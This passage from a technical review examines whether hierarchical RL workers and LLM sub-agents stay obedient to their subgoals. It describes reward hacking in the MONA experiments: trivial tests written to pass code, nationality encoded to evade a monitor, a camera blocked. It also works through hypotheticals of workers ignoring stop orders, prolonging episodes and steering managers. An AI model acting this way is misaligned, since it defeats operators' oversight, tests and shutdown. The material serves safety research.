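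*Subgoal-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also trains the worker before the manager, but the worker learns from reward. It earns up to 1 for completing a subgoal from a fixed list, minus a penalty that grows with time, and trains until it performs satisfactorily. The worker can practise without a manager because the designers define the subgoals in advance.

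The table compares what the designs guarantee about the worker.

| Design | Worker while the manager trains | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO, HAC and standard Director | Keeps learning | Its reward includes no task reward |
| Director with task reward added | Keeps learning | Nothing about its reward, which mixes both objectives |
| SOL on *NetHack* | Keeps learning, in the manager's network | The health option's reward excludes the score |
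| Ahuja and colleagues' language worker | Frozen | Its response to a given history of images and instructions never changes |

Freezing the worker gives the strongest guarantee, because training the manager can't add objectives to weights that don't change. But freezing preserves whatever the worker has already learned. Ahuja and colleagues' worker imitated the movements of people whose practice had included the apple tasks. If some of them headed for the apple before being told to, the worker may have copied that habit, and freezing would have kept it. A frozen worker can also respond badly to instructions that weren't in its training, and a manager trained on task reward may learn to give such instructions if they increase that reward.

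In designs where the worker keeps learning, the guarantee covers only the worker's reward. The worker also learns from estimates of future reward, which in HIRO, Director and SOL extend past the point where the manager would replace the current subgoal.

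## How the long-run objective reaches a worker paid only for subgoals

The manager's long-run objective can still influence the training of a worker that is rewarded only for reaching subgoals. It can do so through value estimates that extend past the end of a subgoal, through weights and gradients that the two levels share, or through selection, when developers train many complete systems and keep the ones with the best scores.

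The evidence is strongest for value estimates because the effect follows from the update formula, although the papers that introduced the main methods don't test their workers for it. Selection has produced the effect in experiments, but only in very simple learners with no manager. The evidence for shared weights is limited, and the clearest experiment on shared gradients passes the worker's reward to the manager rather than the manager's reward to the worker.

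### The last step of a subgoal

The designer of a worker that bootstraps has to decide what its value estimate Q moves towards at the step where the manager replaces the subgoal g with a new one, g′. If r is the reward for that step and s′ is the next state, there are three possible targets:

- r, which ignores everything after the subgoal
- r + γQ(s′, g), which continues as if the old subgoal still held
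- r + γQ(s′, g′), which continues under the new subgoal

In Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), the worker's value estimate never includes rewards earned under the new subgoal. When a move reaches the current subgoal, Levy and colleagues set the discount for that transition to 0, so later rewards don't count. If the worker runs out of moves first, the transition keeps the normal discount and the old subgoal, so the estimate covers further attempts at that subgoal.

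Director splits its simulated experience into 8-step stretches, one for each goal. At the end of each stretch, it adds an estimate of further reward under the same goal. Hafner and colleagues include this estimate so that the worker can learn to reach goals more than 8 steps away.

HIRO is harder to classify. Its published update continues with whatever subgoal holds at the next step, with no exception for the step where the manager issues a new one. But the next subgoal in the worker's saved record comes from the fixed rule that keeps the target in place, which would mean continuing under the old subgoal. The description by Nachum and colleagues fits either reading, so an engineer would have to check the code.

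The same question arises for Cooperative HiErarchical RL (CHER), which Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019) built on the same kind of hierarchy in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They define the worker's return as a sum over the k steps of one subgoal, but their derivation continues the sum through all later steps, with the manager giving a new subgoal every k steps.

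| Method | What the worker's estimate covers after the subgoal ends |
|---|---|
| HAC | Nothing if the worker reached the subgoal, otherwise more attempts at the same one |
| Director | More reward for the same goal |
| HIRO | More reward for the old or the new subgoal, depending on the implementation |
| CHER | Nothing by its definition of the return, later subgoals by its derivation |

Computing the worker's update as if the old subgoal continued gives the worker a long horizon without making the update depend on the manager's plans. The worker's choices still depend only on its state and current subgoal, so it remains bounded. The update also doesn't account for the manager replacing the subgoal, so training gives the worker no reason to prevent or cause the replacement.

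If the worker's value estimate continues under the new subgoal g′, it reflects the manager's plans. The manager picks g′ to earn task reward, so Q(s′, g′) depends on what the manager will do from the state the worker leaves behind. This value resembles ALisp's exit value, except that it counts rewards for later subgoals instead of task reward.

These later points can carry a lot of weight. With a goal horizon of 10 steps, a discount of 0.95 leaves a weight of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, on rewards after the subgoal. A discount of 0.99, which both HIRO and CHER use for their workers, leaves about 0.90. At that discount, if the worker earned the same reward at every step, about 90% of its return at the start of a subgoal would come from later subgoals.

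### Two doors without a task reward

In the two-door room, the near door is 2 steps from the worker and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 4 steps from the worker and 3 from the goal. Suppose the manager orders "leave the room" and then "go to the goal". The worker earns 1 point for completing each order and no task reward. Each step it takes, including the one that earns the point, multiplies the point by 0.95.

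| Door | Point for leaving | Point for reaching the goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.95² = 0.903 | 0.95¹² = 0.540 | 1.443 |
| Far | 0.95⁴ = 0.815 | 0.95⁷ = 0.698 | 1.513 |

A worker whose return stops at the door values the near door at 0.903 and the far door at 0.815, so it takes the near one. A worker that bootstraps into the next subgoal values them at 1.443 and 1.513, so it takes the far one, as it does at any discount above about 0.87. This avoids the loss that a bounded worker causes in this room. The bootstrapping worker would also change doors if the goal moved, although it never receives any task reward.

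This worker has not learned the manager's objective, because it is rewarded only for subgoals. If the manager mistakenly tells it to use the near door, it earns 1.443 by obeying and 0.698 by leaving through the far door, since it then misses the first point. It therefore obeys, whereas a worker that learns from the undiscounted task return would need a bonus of more than 5 to obey.

An order to stop is different because it ends all later subgoals. Suppose the worker normally earns one point every 10 steps and would also earn one point for stopping. When it could collect the point for stopping, the later subgoals are worth about 1.5 points with a discount factor of 0.95 and about 9.5 points with 0.99. At any discount factor above about 0.933, the worker earns more by ignoring the order. This assumes that the worker has learned in training that stopping ends its rewards, and that the manager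 keeps setting subgoals for a worker that disobeys.

The sign of the worker's reward also affects whether it gains from a longer episode. HIRO's worker gets minus its distance from the target, which is never above zero, so it can avoid later penalties by ending the episode early. Kreidieh and colleagues had to deal with this in a task where a two-legged robot dribbles a football and the episode ends if it falls. They kept the worker's reward positive by adding the largest possible distance to it, so that a fall would lose the worker future reward. This makes sense for a robot that needs to stay upright, but it also gives a worker whose reward estimates cover later subgoals a reason to prolong any episode, including one that an operator wants to end.

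A bootstrapping worker can also gain by steering the manager towards easy subgoals. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a hallway. The direct route takes 4 steps, after which the manager orders a delivery 20 steps away. Another route takes 5 steps but is steep enough to run down the battery, so the manager next orders the robot to dock at a charger 2 steps away. With a reward of 1 per subgoal, discounted by 0.95 per step, the worker's return over the two subgoals is 0.815 + 0.292 = 1.107 on the direct route and 0.774 + 0.698 = 1.472 on the steep one. The worker therefore takes the steep route, which delays the delivery even though the worker completes every order it gets.

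In HAC, the worker has some influence over which subgoals it gets, because the manager learns to avoid subgoals that the worker misses in tests. But the worker's value estimates never include the manager's next subgoal, so training doesn't reward it for missing a subgoal on purpose.

Cutting the return at the end of each subgoal removes both incentives, but it brings back the loss at the near door and makes distant subgoals harder to learn. Continuing the return under the old subgoal keeps the longer horizon without rewarding the worker for what the manager does next.

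### Shared weights

Many hierarchies share some weights between levels. In FeUdal Networks, one perception module processes the screen for both the manager and the worker, so updates made for one level can change the other's input. In Director, both levels take the world model's latent state as input, and the world model is trained partly to predict the task reward. The worker's input therefore probably contains task information even in the standard version, where the worker's reward contains none.

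Shared perception removes some of the information hiding of the 1993 feudal scheme, but the worker's own reward still determines which actions its training reinforces. Sharing the layers that choose actions could affect the worker more directly. In SOL, for example, the option that gains health and the option that gains points share a network, so an update that makes the points option fight more could make the health option fight more too. The health reward would counteract this, but perhaps too weakly in situations that rarely occur while the health option is running.

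This is plausible, but the published results for merged networks in the ant hierarchies and SOL measure only performance, so they don't show what happens when a subgoal conflicts with the task. A direct test would train two otherwise identical systems, one with shared weights and one without, and give both workers the same harmful subgoals.

### Gradients through the goal

CHER connects the two levels during training by letting the worker's return count towards the manager's objective:

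η′ = η_m + λη_w

Here η_m is the manager's task return, η_w is the worker's subgoal return and λ sets how much the worker's return counts. To update the manager, CHER treats the goal as a direct connection between the two networks and backpropagates from the worker's reward and value estimate through the goal to the manager's weights. This shifts the manager towards goals with a higher estimated worker return. The worker's weights are updated only to raise its subgoal return.

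The purpose is to help the manager tell a bad goal from a good goal that the worker can't yet reach. In the ordinary hierarchy, both produce a low task return. Kreidieh and colleagues compared CHER with the same system at λ = 0, using 10 runs of each. In Ant Gather, CHER's best return was 4.10 ± 0.18, against 3.04 ± 0.54. In a traffic simulation, where one policy controls some of the cars on a congested highway, CHER's best return was 4546 ± 431, against 3852 ± 200. CHER learned more slowly than the ordinary hierarchy at first on both tasks, but it learned the football task in half as many steps as HIRO.

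The weights λ behind these results were small, between 0.005 and 0.02. In Ant Gather, very small values of λ improved the worker's subgoal return but barely changed the task return. Moderate values slowed early learning but later led to better results. Larger values slowed training further or stopped it, and did not raise the worker's return much above its level at the best λ.

A hypothetical example shows how too large a weight λ on the worker's return could do harm. Suppose a useful subgoal brings a task return of 3 and a worker return of −40 because the target is far away, while an easy subgoal brings 1 and −5. With λ = 0.01, the useful subgoal is worth 2.6 to the manager and the easy one 0.95. With λ = 0.1, they are worth −1 and 0.5, so the manager chooses the easy subgoal. The two are worth the same at a λ of about 0.057. Above that value, the worker's return counts for enough in the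 manager's objective that the manager does better by setting the easy subgoal, even though it brings less task return.

Under CHER, success at subgoals is therefore a poor measure of a worker's obedience, because its subgoal return can rise either when it follows goals better or when the manager sets goals that suit it. Kreidieh and colleagues also found that the worker's policy changed less between updates under CHER, which gives the manager a steadier system to learn from. They proved a bound on how much a goal's outcome can change when the worker's policy changes slightly, but the bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the goal horizon, so it may be too loose to be useful in practice.

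### Selecting whole systems by their scores

Developers usually train a hierarchy many times, with different settings and random starting points, and keep the systems with the highest task scores. This selection uses the task reward even if no worker ever receives it. In the two-door room, suppose the manager wrongly orders workers to use the near door, but one of them happens to have learned to use the far door anyway. Its system gets a return of 3 while the others get −2, so the developers keep that system.

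In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection can undo a short training horizon. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not act on it more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had. The incentive to pursue the overall task is supposed to be hidden in this sense from a worker that learns only from subgoal reward. They asked whether changing the learning algorithm can reveal such an incentive without changing the reward.

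Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the reward for each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect, and one that also values later rewards should cooperate. The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and was trained only on the current reward.

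Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary learners almost never acted on the hidden incentive. Learners in large populations often did, and more often when T was smaller. In a second test, the learner predicted random numbers and could make later ones easier to predict by making a worse guess now. The results were similar.

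Under the reward table, cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, so a learner that cooperates with a steady probability p earns p/2 − 1/2 per round on average. Training that compares whole learners therefore favours a high p, while training that compares actions within a round favours a low one.

This also helps explain why selection had an effect even with T = 1, when it used the reward from only one step. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

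Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without selection. They ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the better one, with the discount γ set to 0 and 10% random exploration. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. While it mostly cooperates, its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that follow cooperation, where cooperating pays 0. When it switches to defecting, most rounds soon follow a defection, where defecting pays −1/2, so its estimate for defecting drops and it switches back. Setting the discount to zero therefore does not guarantee behaviour that ignores later rewards.

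They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. Each learner then faces the result of another learner's last move, so its cooperation benefits a competitor. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with 10 learners and T = 1 the swapped learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

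Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, whose recommendations changed users' interests and which users stayed. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also shifted the users faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners above 60% accuracy, and below that population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Weak performance in a small test may therefore hide an incentive that a more capable system would act on.

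These learners had no manager, but comparing actions and comparing learners can also give different results for a worker. Suppose each return in the two-door room stops at the end of its subgoal. A worker that takes the near door earns 0.903 for leaving and 0.599 for the 10 steps to the goal, a total of 1.502. One that takes the far door earns 0.815 and 0.857, a total of 1.672. Training on each subgoal separately favours the near door, while selecting workers by their total subgoal reward favours the far one. Selecting by task score could also favour workers that override explicit orders.

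The strength of this pressure depends on how developers select systems. Picking the best of 100 finished systems can only favour behaviours that some of them already have. Population-based training copies weights repeatedly during training, so small deviations can accumulate. The worker's subgoal reward counteracts these deviations between rounds of selection, which fits the finding that frequent selection has a stronger effect. FeUdal Networks reported scores from the best five of 100 randomly drawn settings, which is much milder selection than the kind that changed the behaviour of Krueger's learners.

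### Short-horizon training and short-horizon reasoning

A worker trained on a short horizon could still reason about later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on AI safety, makes this argument about agents with a discount factor of zero, which it calls myopic. It suggests that myopia might prevent deception, because an agent that deceives its trainers gives up reward now for reward later. But it argues that myopic training, though it may produce myopic reasoning, does not guarantee it.

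Their example is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But the agent may know that earlier versions of itself reason the same way. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. The agent might then refrain for the sake of its own current reward.

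Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. If pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of them, its expected loss exceeds the 1 point it gains. The essay applies this to an agent that doesn't know whether it is still in training.

A worker reasoning the same way would conclude that it should leave the room by the far door, because if it does, earlier copies of it probably left things in good order too. Krueger's Q-learner came to behave similarly without any reasoning, because its estimates reflected the link between its past and present moves. The networks that control a simulated ant show no sign of reasoning about copies of themselves, so the essay's argument matters mainly for workers capable of general reasoning.

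The essay also points out that a short horizon does not determine an agent's goal. An agent could pursue "do not press the button" within a single step, and any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. The essay describes the worst case, an agent whose immediate goal is to do well in training, as unlikely in practice because it seems more complicated than most training objectives. It suggests deliberately giving agents a limited decision theory, under which they would always defect against copies of themselves. One commenter on the essay doubts that this would be easier than giving the agents the right goals.

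Another commenter replies that the training method matters. Policy-gradient training reinforces single actions, so it should teach a reward-seeking agent to press the button and defect against its copies, if training includes similar situations. Methods that select whole policies, such as population-based training, could teach the opposite. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure of their situation, and expects that an agent that reasons for long enough could end up acting on long-term values.

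A more pessimistic reply is that rewarding short-horizon behaviour is unlikely to produce short-horizon reasoning, and that training will probably have to act on the mechanism inside the network. Krueger's results are partial evidence against this, since the ordinary learners had only a short-horizon reward and almost never cooperated. But those learners were too simple to reason about their predecessors, so the results don't show how the same reward would affect a worker capable of that reasoning.

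## Managers and sub-agents built from language models

A developer can build a hierarchy from a language model without designing a new network, by prompting one copy to plan and delegate and other copies to do one subtask each. The planning copy is the manager, usually called an orchestrator or planner in this field, and the others are its workers, or sub-agents. Each subgoal is a sentence such as "find the population of each city on this list". The worker pursues it by calling tools such as a web search, then sends back a short report. These workers can guess the larger task much more easily than the networks that moved a simulated ant, because a subgoal in plain English often reveals its purpose.

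*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 works and found three recurring ways to train an orchestrator and its sub-agents. The most common, which also uses the fewest resources, is to freeze the sub-agents and train only the orchestrator. In joint training, all policies update together and share a baseline (the result against which training compares each attempt), but each computes its own advantage. In decoupled training, each policy learns from its own signal, ideally with a central critic that estimates value for the whole team. Joint training tends to be unstable without extra normalisation, and decoupled training takes the most engineering. This classification describes which weights change, but systems of the same type differ in what the sub-agents' reward contains.

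### Freezing the sub-agents

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task into subtasks and runs sub-agents on them in parallel. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* reports that reinforcement learning improves only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents keep their existing abilities. The orchestrator's reward combines the quality of the final result, the amount of real parallel work, and the share of subtasks completed. The last two are meant to keep the orchestrator from handing everything to one sub-agent or inventing meaningless subtasks to raise its metrics. According to Zhang, the weights on these two rewards fall to zero as training goes on.

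The sub-agents do not learn during this training, but the orchestrator can still adapt to them. While the completion reward lasts, it encourages the orchestrator to assign subtasks that the sub-agents find easy, much as the worker's return did when Kreidieh and colleagues added it to the manager's objective.

*Agent Swarm*, a later Kimi page that names a K3 version, gives the company's own figure of 3 to 4.5 times fewer "critical steps" than a single agent on large searches, with up to 300 sub-agents. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, tested K2.5 as an orchestrator. K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time through parallel work. Running many workers is therefore an imperfect sign of a good division of labour.

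Freezing also works when the developer can't change the worker's weights. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to edit a frozen agent's context before each step. It can delete, merge or rewrite any message, and it learns from the agent's final answer and from penalties, such as one for letting the context grow too long. On a web-search benchmark, the average accuracy of four frozen agents rose from 24.2% to 33.6%. The same editor without training lowered it to 22.0%, so the gain came from training.

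Yi and colleagues froze the worker agent and trained editors to change its context. They found that the trained editors kept the task's constraints in the context, which helps the worker follow instructions. But an editor could also drop an operator's correction from the context if workers that never saw it scored higher, and freezing the worker would not prevent this.

### The final answer as the worker's reward

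Several systems that update the worker use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. This gives an advantage estimate without a separate value network.

*Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) describes MATPO, in which one model acts as both planner and worker. Each planner attempt is grouped with the worker attempts it requested. Training scores the planner's final answers for accuracy, turns the scores into advantages, and copies each planner attempt's advantage to all its worker attempts. If the planner tries a question four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the normalised advantages are about 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for each of the others.

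MATPO copies the planner's advantage to its workers, so every worker in the successful attempt gets 1.73, whether or not it did what the planner asked. If the planner asked for the population of the wrong city and a worker returned the right city's population, the update makes that deviation more likely. A worker that followed a bad instruction exactly in a failed attempt gets −0.58. Zhang lists MATPO as decoupled training with a separate advantage for each role, but copying the advantage makes it closer to a shared team reward.

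*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) introduces M-GRPO, which trains the main agent and the sub-agent as separate models on separate servers, each with its own objective. Zhang treats it as the standard example of decoupled training, although it builds on GRPO rather than on a learned critic. The sub-agent's objective still includes the overall task, because the main agent's server writes its rewards to a shared database and the sub-agent's server uses them to compute the sub-agent's reward. M-GRPO therefore separates the weights fully but the objectives only partly.

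In Context-Folding, Zhang's main example of joint training, an agent opens a branch for a subtask and later folds the result back into its main thread. A branch gets roughly the main task's reward, plus 0.2 if it kept to its scope or minus 0.2 if it strayed. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a branch that strayed in a successful run gets 0.8, and one that kept to its scope in a failed run gets 0.2. Straying increases a branch's expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. The ±0.2 has the same role as the weight α in FeUdal Networks.

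*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also uses one model for the planner and the workers, with a different prompt for each role. To assign credit more precisely, it uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each agent contributed to the result. This would stop a worker that did little from sharing in the credit for a success. It wouldn't make workers more obedient, because a worker that helped by ignoring its instructions would still get credit.

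### One model that plans, switches and acts

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole hierarchy into a single output. At each turn the model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoals might be to find the cup, clean it and put it away.

No reward depends on reaching a subgoal. The action's update uses the error

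δ = r + γV_next − V_low(s, g)

where r is the task reward for the turn and V_low is the expected return to the end of the task under subgoal g. During a subgoal, V_next is V_low at the next state. On the subgoal's last turn it is V_high, the expected return when the model is about to choose a new subgoal. The action level therefore learns from everything that follows its subgoal, as the sub-policies of option-critic do.

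The switch decision has its own update, in which β is the probability of switching. The advantage of switching is (1 − β)(V_high − V_low), and the advantage of keeping the current subgoal is −β(V_high − V_low). For example, with β = 0.2, V_high = 0.7 and V_low = 0.6, switching gets 0.08 and keeping gets −0.02. Option-critic's terminations were trained on a similar comparison and tended to collapse, but HiPER's did not. Its model switched more often early in training and later held subgoals for several turns.

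HiPER's final model completed 97.4% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, compared with 90.8% for the best earlier method. Part of the improvement came from the output format alone. Using a smaller model, Peng and colleagues gave HiPER's prompt to two other methods. A standard single-level method rose from 68.2% to 81.3%, and the best earlier method rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, while HiPER reached 95.3%. Writing down a subgoal seems to help even when training treats the agent as a single level. These averages cover only three runs each.

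### Rewards for the subtask

*Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the feudal scheme. It operates a phone with two separate 3-billion-parameter models. The high-level model reads the task and the screen and writes an instruction such as "click on the Chrome icon to open the browser". The low-level model gets the screen and the instruction, and outputs one tap or swipe. The two models take turns training, with one held fixed while the other learns. The low-level model gets a reward of 1 for completing its subgoal and 0 otherwise, and no reward from later steps.

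The formula for this reward is less feudal than its description, because it checks whether the action matches a reference action in type and, within a tolerance, in screen position. The reference comes from a recorded demonstration of the same task by a larger pair of models. Matching it is equivalent to completing the subgoal as long as the high-level model's instruction agrees with the demonstration. If the high-level model mistakenly says to open the settings when the demonstration opened Chrome, the formula gives 0 to a low-level model that taps the settings icon and 1 to one that taps Chrome.

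The low-level model then gets more reward for serving the task than for obeying the manager, though it has little basis for serving the task because it sees the screen but not the task. At most, it could learn which icons people's tasks usually require. Wu and colleagues did not test how their model responds to a wrong instruction. The case shows that a subgoal reward needs a check that depends on the subgoal itself.

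The high-level model's reward depends on correct formatting, how closely the low-level model matches the reference, and whether a large frozen model judges the instruction likely to help the task. The manager therefore earns more reward when its worker succeeds, as Kimi's orchestrator does.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents STEP-HRL, a system that ties the worker's reward to its subtask. The worker receives a reward of 1 on the step that completes the subtask and 0 on all other steps. It sees the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary of its progress, but not the overall task. The manager learns from the environment's reward. This is close to Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding and information hiding. The one large difference is that the manager, the worker and a third role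 that writes the summaries all share the same weights, and only the value networks are separate.

| System | Worker's reward | Weights | Does the final outcome enter the worker's update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi's Agent Swarm | None while the orchestrator trains | Workers frozen | No |
| MATPO | The planner's advantage for its final answer | One model in both roles | Yes, directly |
| M-GRPO | Computed with the main agent's rewards | Separate models | Yes |
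| HiPER | Task reward | One model writes subgoal and action | Yes, through value estimates |
| Hi-Agent | 1 for matching the reference action | Separate models | Only through the choice of reference actions |
| STEP-HRL | 1 for completing the subtask | One model, separate value networks | Not through the reward, but the high level's updates change the same weights |

The measured gains don't follow this division. The next table shows results for three of the systems that update their workers, each against the strongest alternative its developers compared it with.

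| System | Benchmark | Success rate | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER, 7-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | 97.4% | 90.8% |
| HiPER, 7-billion-parameter model | WebShop, simulated online shopping | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| Hi-Agent | Android-in-the-Wild, phone tasks | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| STEP-HRL, Mistral-7B model | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 97.0% | 76.9% |

A worker trained on the task's return and one trained on subtask completion both do very well on ALFWorld. The two experiments used different models and data, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods, but neither reward seems necessary for a high score there. A developer who wants a bounded worker could probably use the subtask reward on these tasks without losing much performance.

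### One set of weights, two roles

HiPER, MATPO and STEP-HRL use the same parameters for the planner and the worker, so there is no separate worker for an engineer to examine. The parameters that act on a subtask also contain whatever the planner learned in training about earning the final reward. Only the prompt (or, in HiPER, the position in the output) determines which role they play.

The definition of a bounded worker still applies, but a language model can satisfy it too easily. If the worker's prompt leaves out the later part of the task, changes to that part can't affect what the worker does. The same was true of HAAR's worker, but it saw little beyond its own joint angles, whereas a language model can infer a good deal about the larger task from its subtask. For example, "Compare the refund policies of these three airlines" suggests a traveller who may cancel. A model that has learned,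 as a planner, which findings lead to accepted answers might slant the comparison towards those findings when it acts as the worker.

A worker like this would be pursuing its best guess at the manager's objective, and changing the hidden task would never reveal that. The experimenter would have to change the wording instead, for example by giving a subtask whose literal instructions conflict with its apparent purpose, and see which one the worker follows.

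When the manager and worker share weights, an operator also can't freeze one while training the other. Retraining the model to be a more obedient worker changes the planner too. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) provides some evidence of the size of this effect. In one of its workflows, three generators propose answers and an aggregator combines them. The experimenters measured how far each role's outputs drifted during training using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the aggregator's drift never exceeded 0.49 with separate weights but reached 4.67 with shared weights. The generators drifted less with shared weights, reaching a maximum of 1.41, compared with 10.8 with separate weights.

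Most likely, the generators' updates also changed the aggregator, while the aggregator's role limited the generators' drift. This evidence comes from one pair of runs, and drift doesn't reveal what either role came to pursue, but it suggests that training either role in a shared model can affect the other. A subtask reward like STEP-HRL's could push the planner towards short-horizon habits, just as the planner's reward could give the worker long-horizon ones.

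A similar problem can arise after training with frozen sub-agents. If a developer also deploys the improved orchestrator's weights as the sub-agents, the new sub-agents have everything the orchestrator learned from the final outcome.

### Deciding when to stop

Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to give a task to, what to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Among the works he had collected by 4 May 2026, he found no method that explicitly trains the stopping decision with reinforcement learning. The systems stop when an outside check accepts the answer or they reach a fixed step limit. His collection is curated rather than complete, so he may have missed such a method.

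HiPER trains the decision to end a subgoal, but not the decision to end the task. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives its orchestrator only two actions, delegating a subtask or finishing with an answer. Its stated objective is success minus a weighted cost, which would reward stopping at the right time. But the model was trained by imitating expert runs, so it learned to finish when the expert finished. *ParaAgent* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single agent and gives a reward of −0.5 if the agent uses all 15 turns without answering. That penalty encourages the agent to answer within the limit, but it doesn't favor an answer on turn 3 over one on turn 15.

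Zhang suggests adding a stop action and training it on a return that subtracts a penalty for each further step. That would save computation, but it wouldn't make the system easier to interrupt. An orchestrator trained this way stops when another step is no longer worth the penalty. If an operator asks it to stop while it could still gain more reward, this training gives it no incentive to comply.

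### Short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method that addresses the horizon directly. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximise

r^I + r^A

and nothing that comes later. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without looking at what the action led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

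MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward through a plan its designers would reject. Farquhar and colleagues built three settings in which such a plan earns high reward. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping the rewards the same and changing only the optimisation horizon.

In the first setting, a language model writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code and earns reward when the code passes those tests. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

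The second setting is a loan decision. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. By construction, nationality predicts the correct answer perfectly and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to encode it anyway, by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance collapsed, but the MONA agent still scored about as high as is possible without using nationality.

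The third is a grid in which an agent is meant to push only one block into a hole. Each block in the hole earns a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can score twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in one block, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Almost by definition, it earns less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues expect it would rarely find a move as surprising as Move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved that move beforehand. In the grid, adding noise to the approval made the myopic agent fail more often, though some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without hacking. Farquhar and colleagues didn't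 recommend MONA for the systems of the time. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that prints the expected test outputs.

In a hierarchy, MONA's cut-off corresponds to ending a worker's return when its subgoal ends, and the approval replaces the missing exit value. Schultink and colleagues' subsidies worked in a similar way, but they came from the manager's learned values. A further experiment on the loan task shows why this difference matters. Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by having a frozen copy of the agent make the loan decision and scoring the result. The hacking came back, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone revealed the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy.

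That agent was in effect a worker writing a report for a manager. It had a one-step horizon and its manager never learned, but its reward included the outcome, and it learned to influence the next decision. MATPO, M-GRPO and the advantage-based rewards of Li and colleagues all give the worker a reward that depends on what happened later, so none of them counts as bounded training by MONA's standard.

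Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the MONA agent keeps an incentive to control its approval, so a worker trained this way would still gain by making its manager think well of a poor report. The method does not guarantee short-horizon behaviour, because it removes only one source of pressure towards long-horizon plans, and a model may bring others from its earlier training. However, MONA worked in the small coding and loan tasks even though the same language model, with shared weights, performed both steps.

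The MONA experiments had no manager that learned alongside the worker, and no worker received a subgoal that conflicted with the task or an order to stop. The language-model episodes were only two steps long. If a manager approves the worker's steps and also learns from the task's return, it will come to approve whatever tends to precede success, a problem that fixed approval avoids. Each approval would still be made in advance, as MONA requires, but after enough updates the approvals would reflect the outcomes that MONA was designed to keep out of the worker's training.

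## Testing whether a worker still follows its subgoals

An engineer can check in the code what a worker learns from, but finding out whether the trained worker still follows its subgoals requires giving it subgoals and watching what it does. The experimenter has to choose these subgoals, because a competent manager seldom sets subgoals that conflict with the task. If the worker doesn't follow a subgoal, the experimenter also has to rule out that it is merely unskilled or unresponsive.

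### Holding a goal fixed

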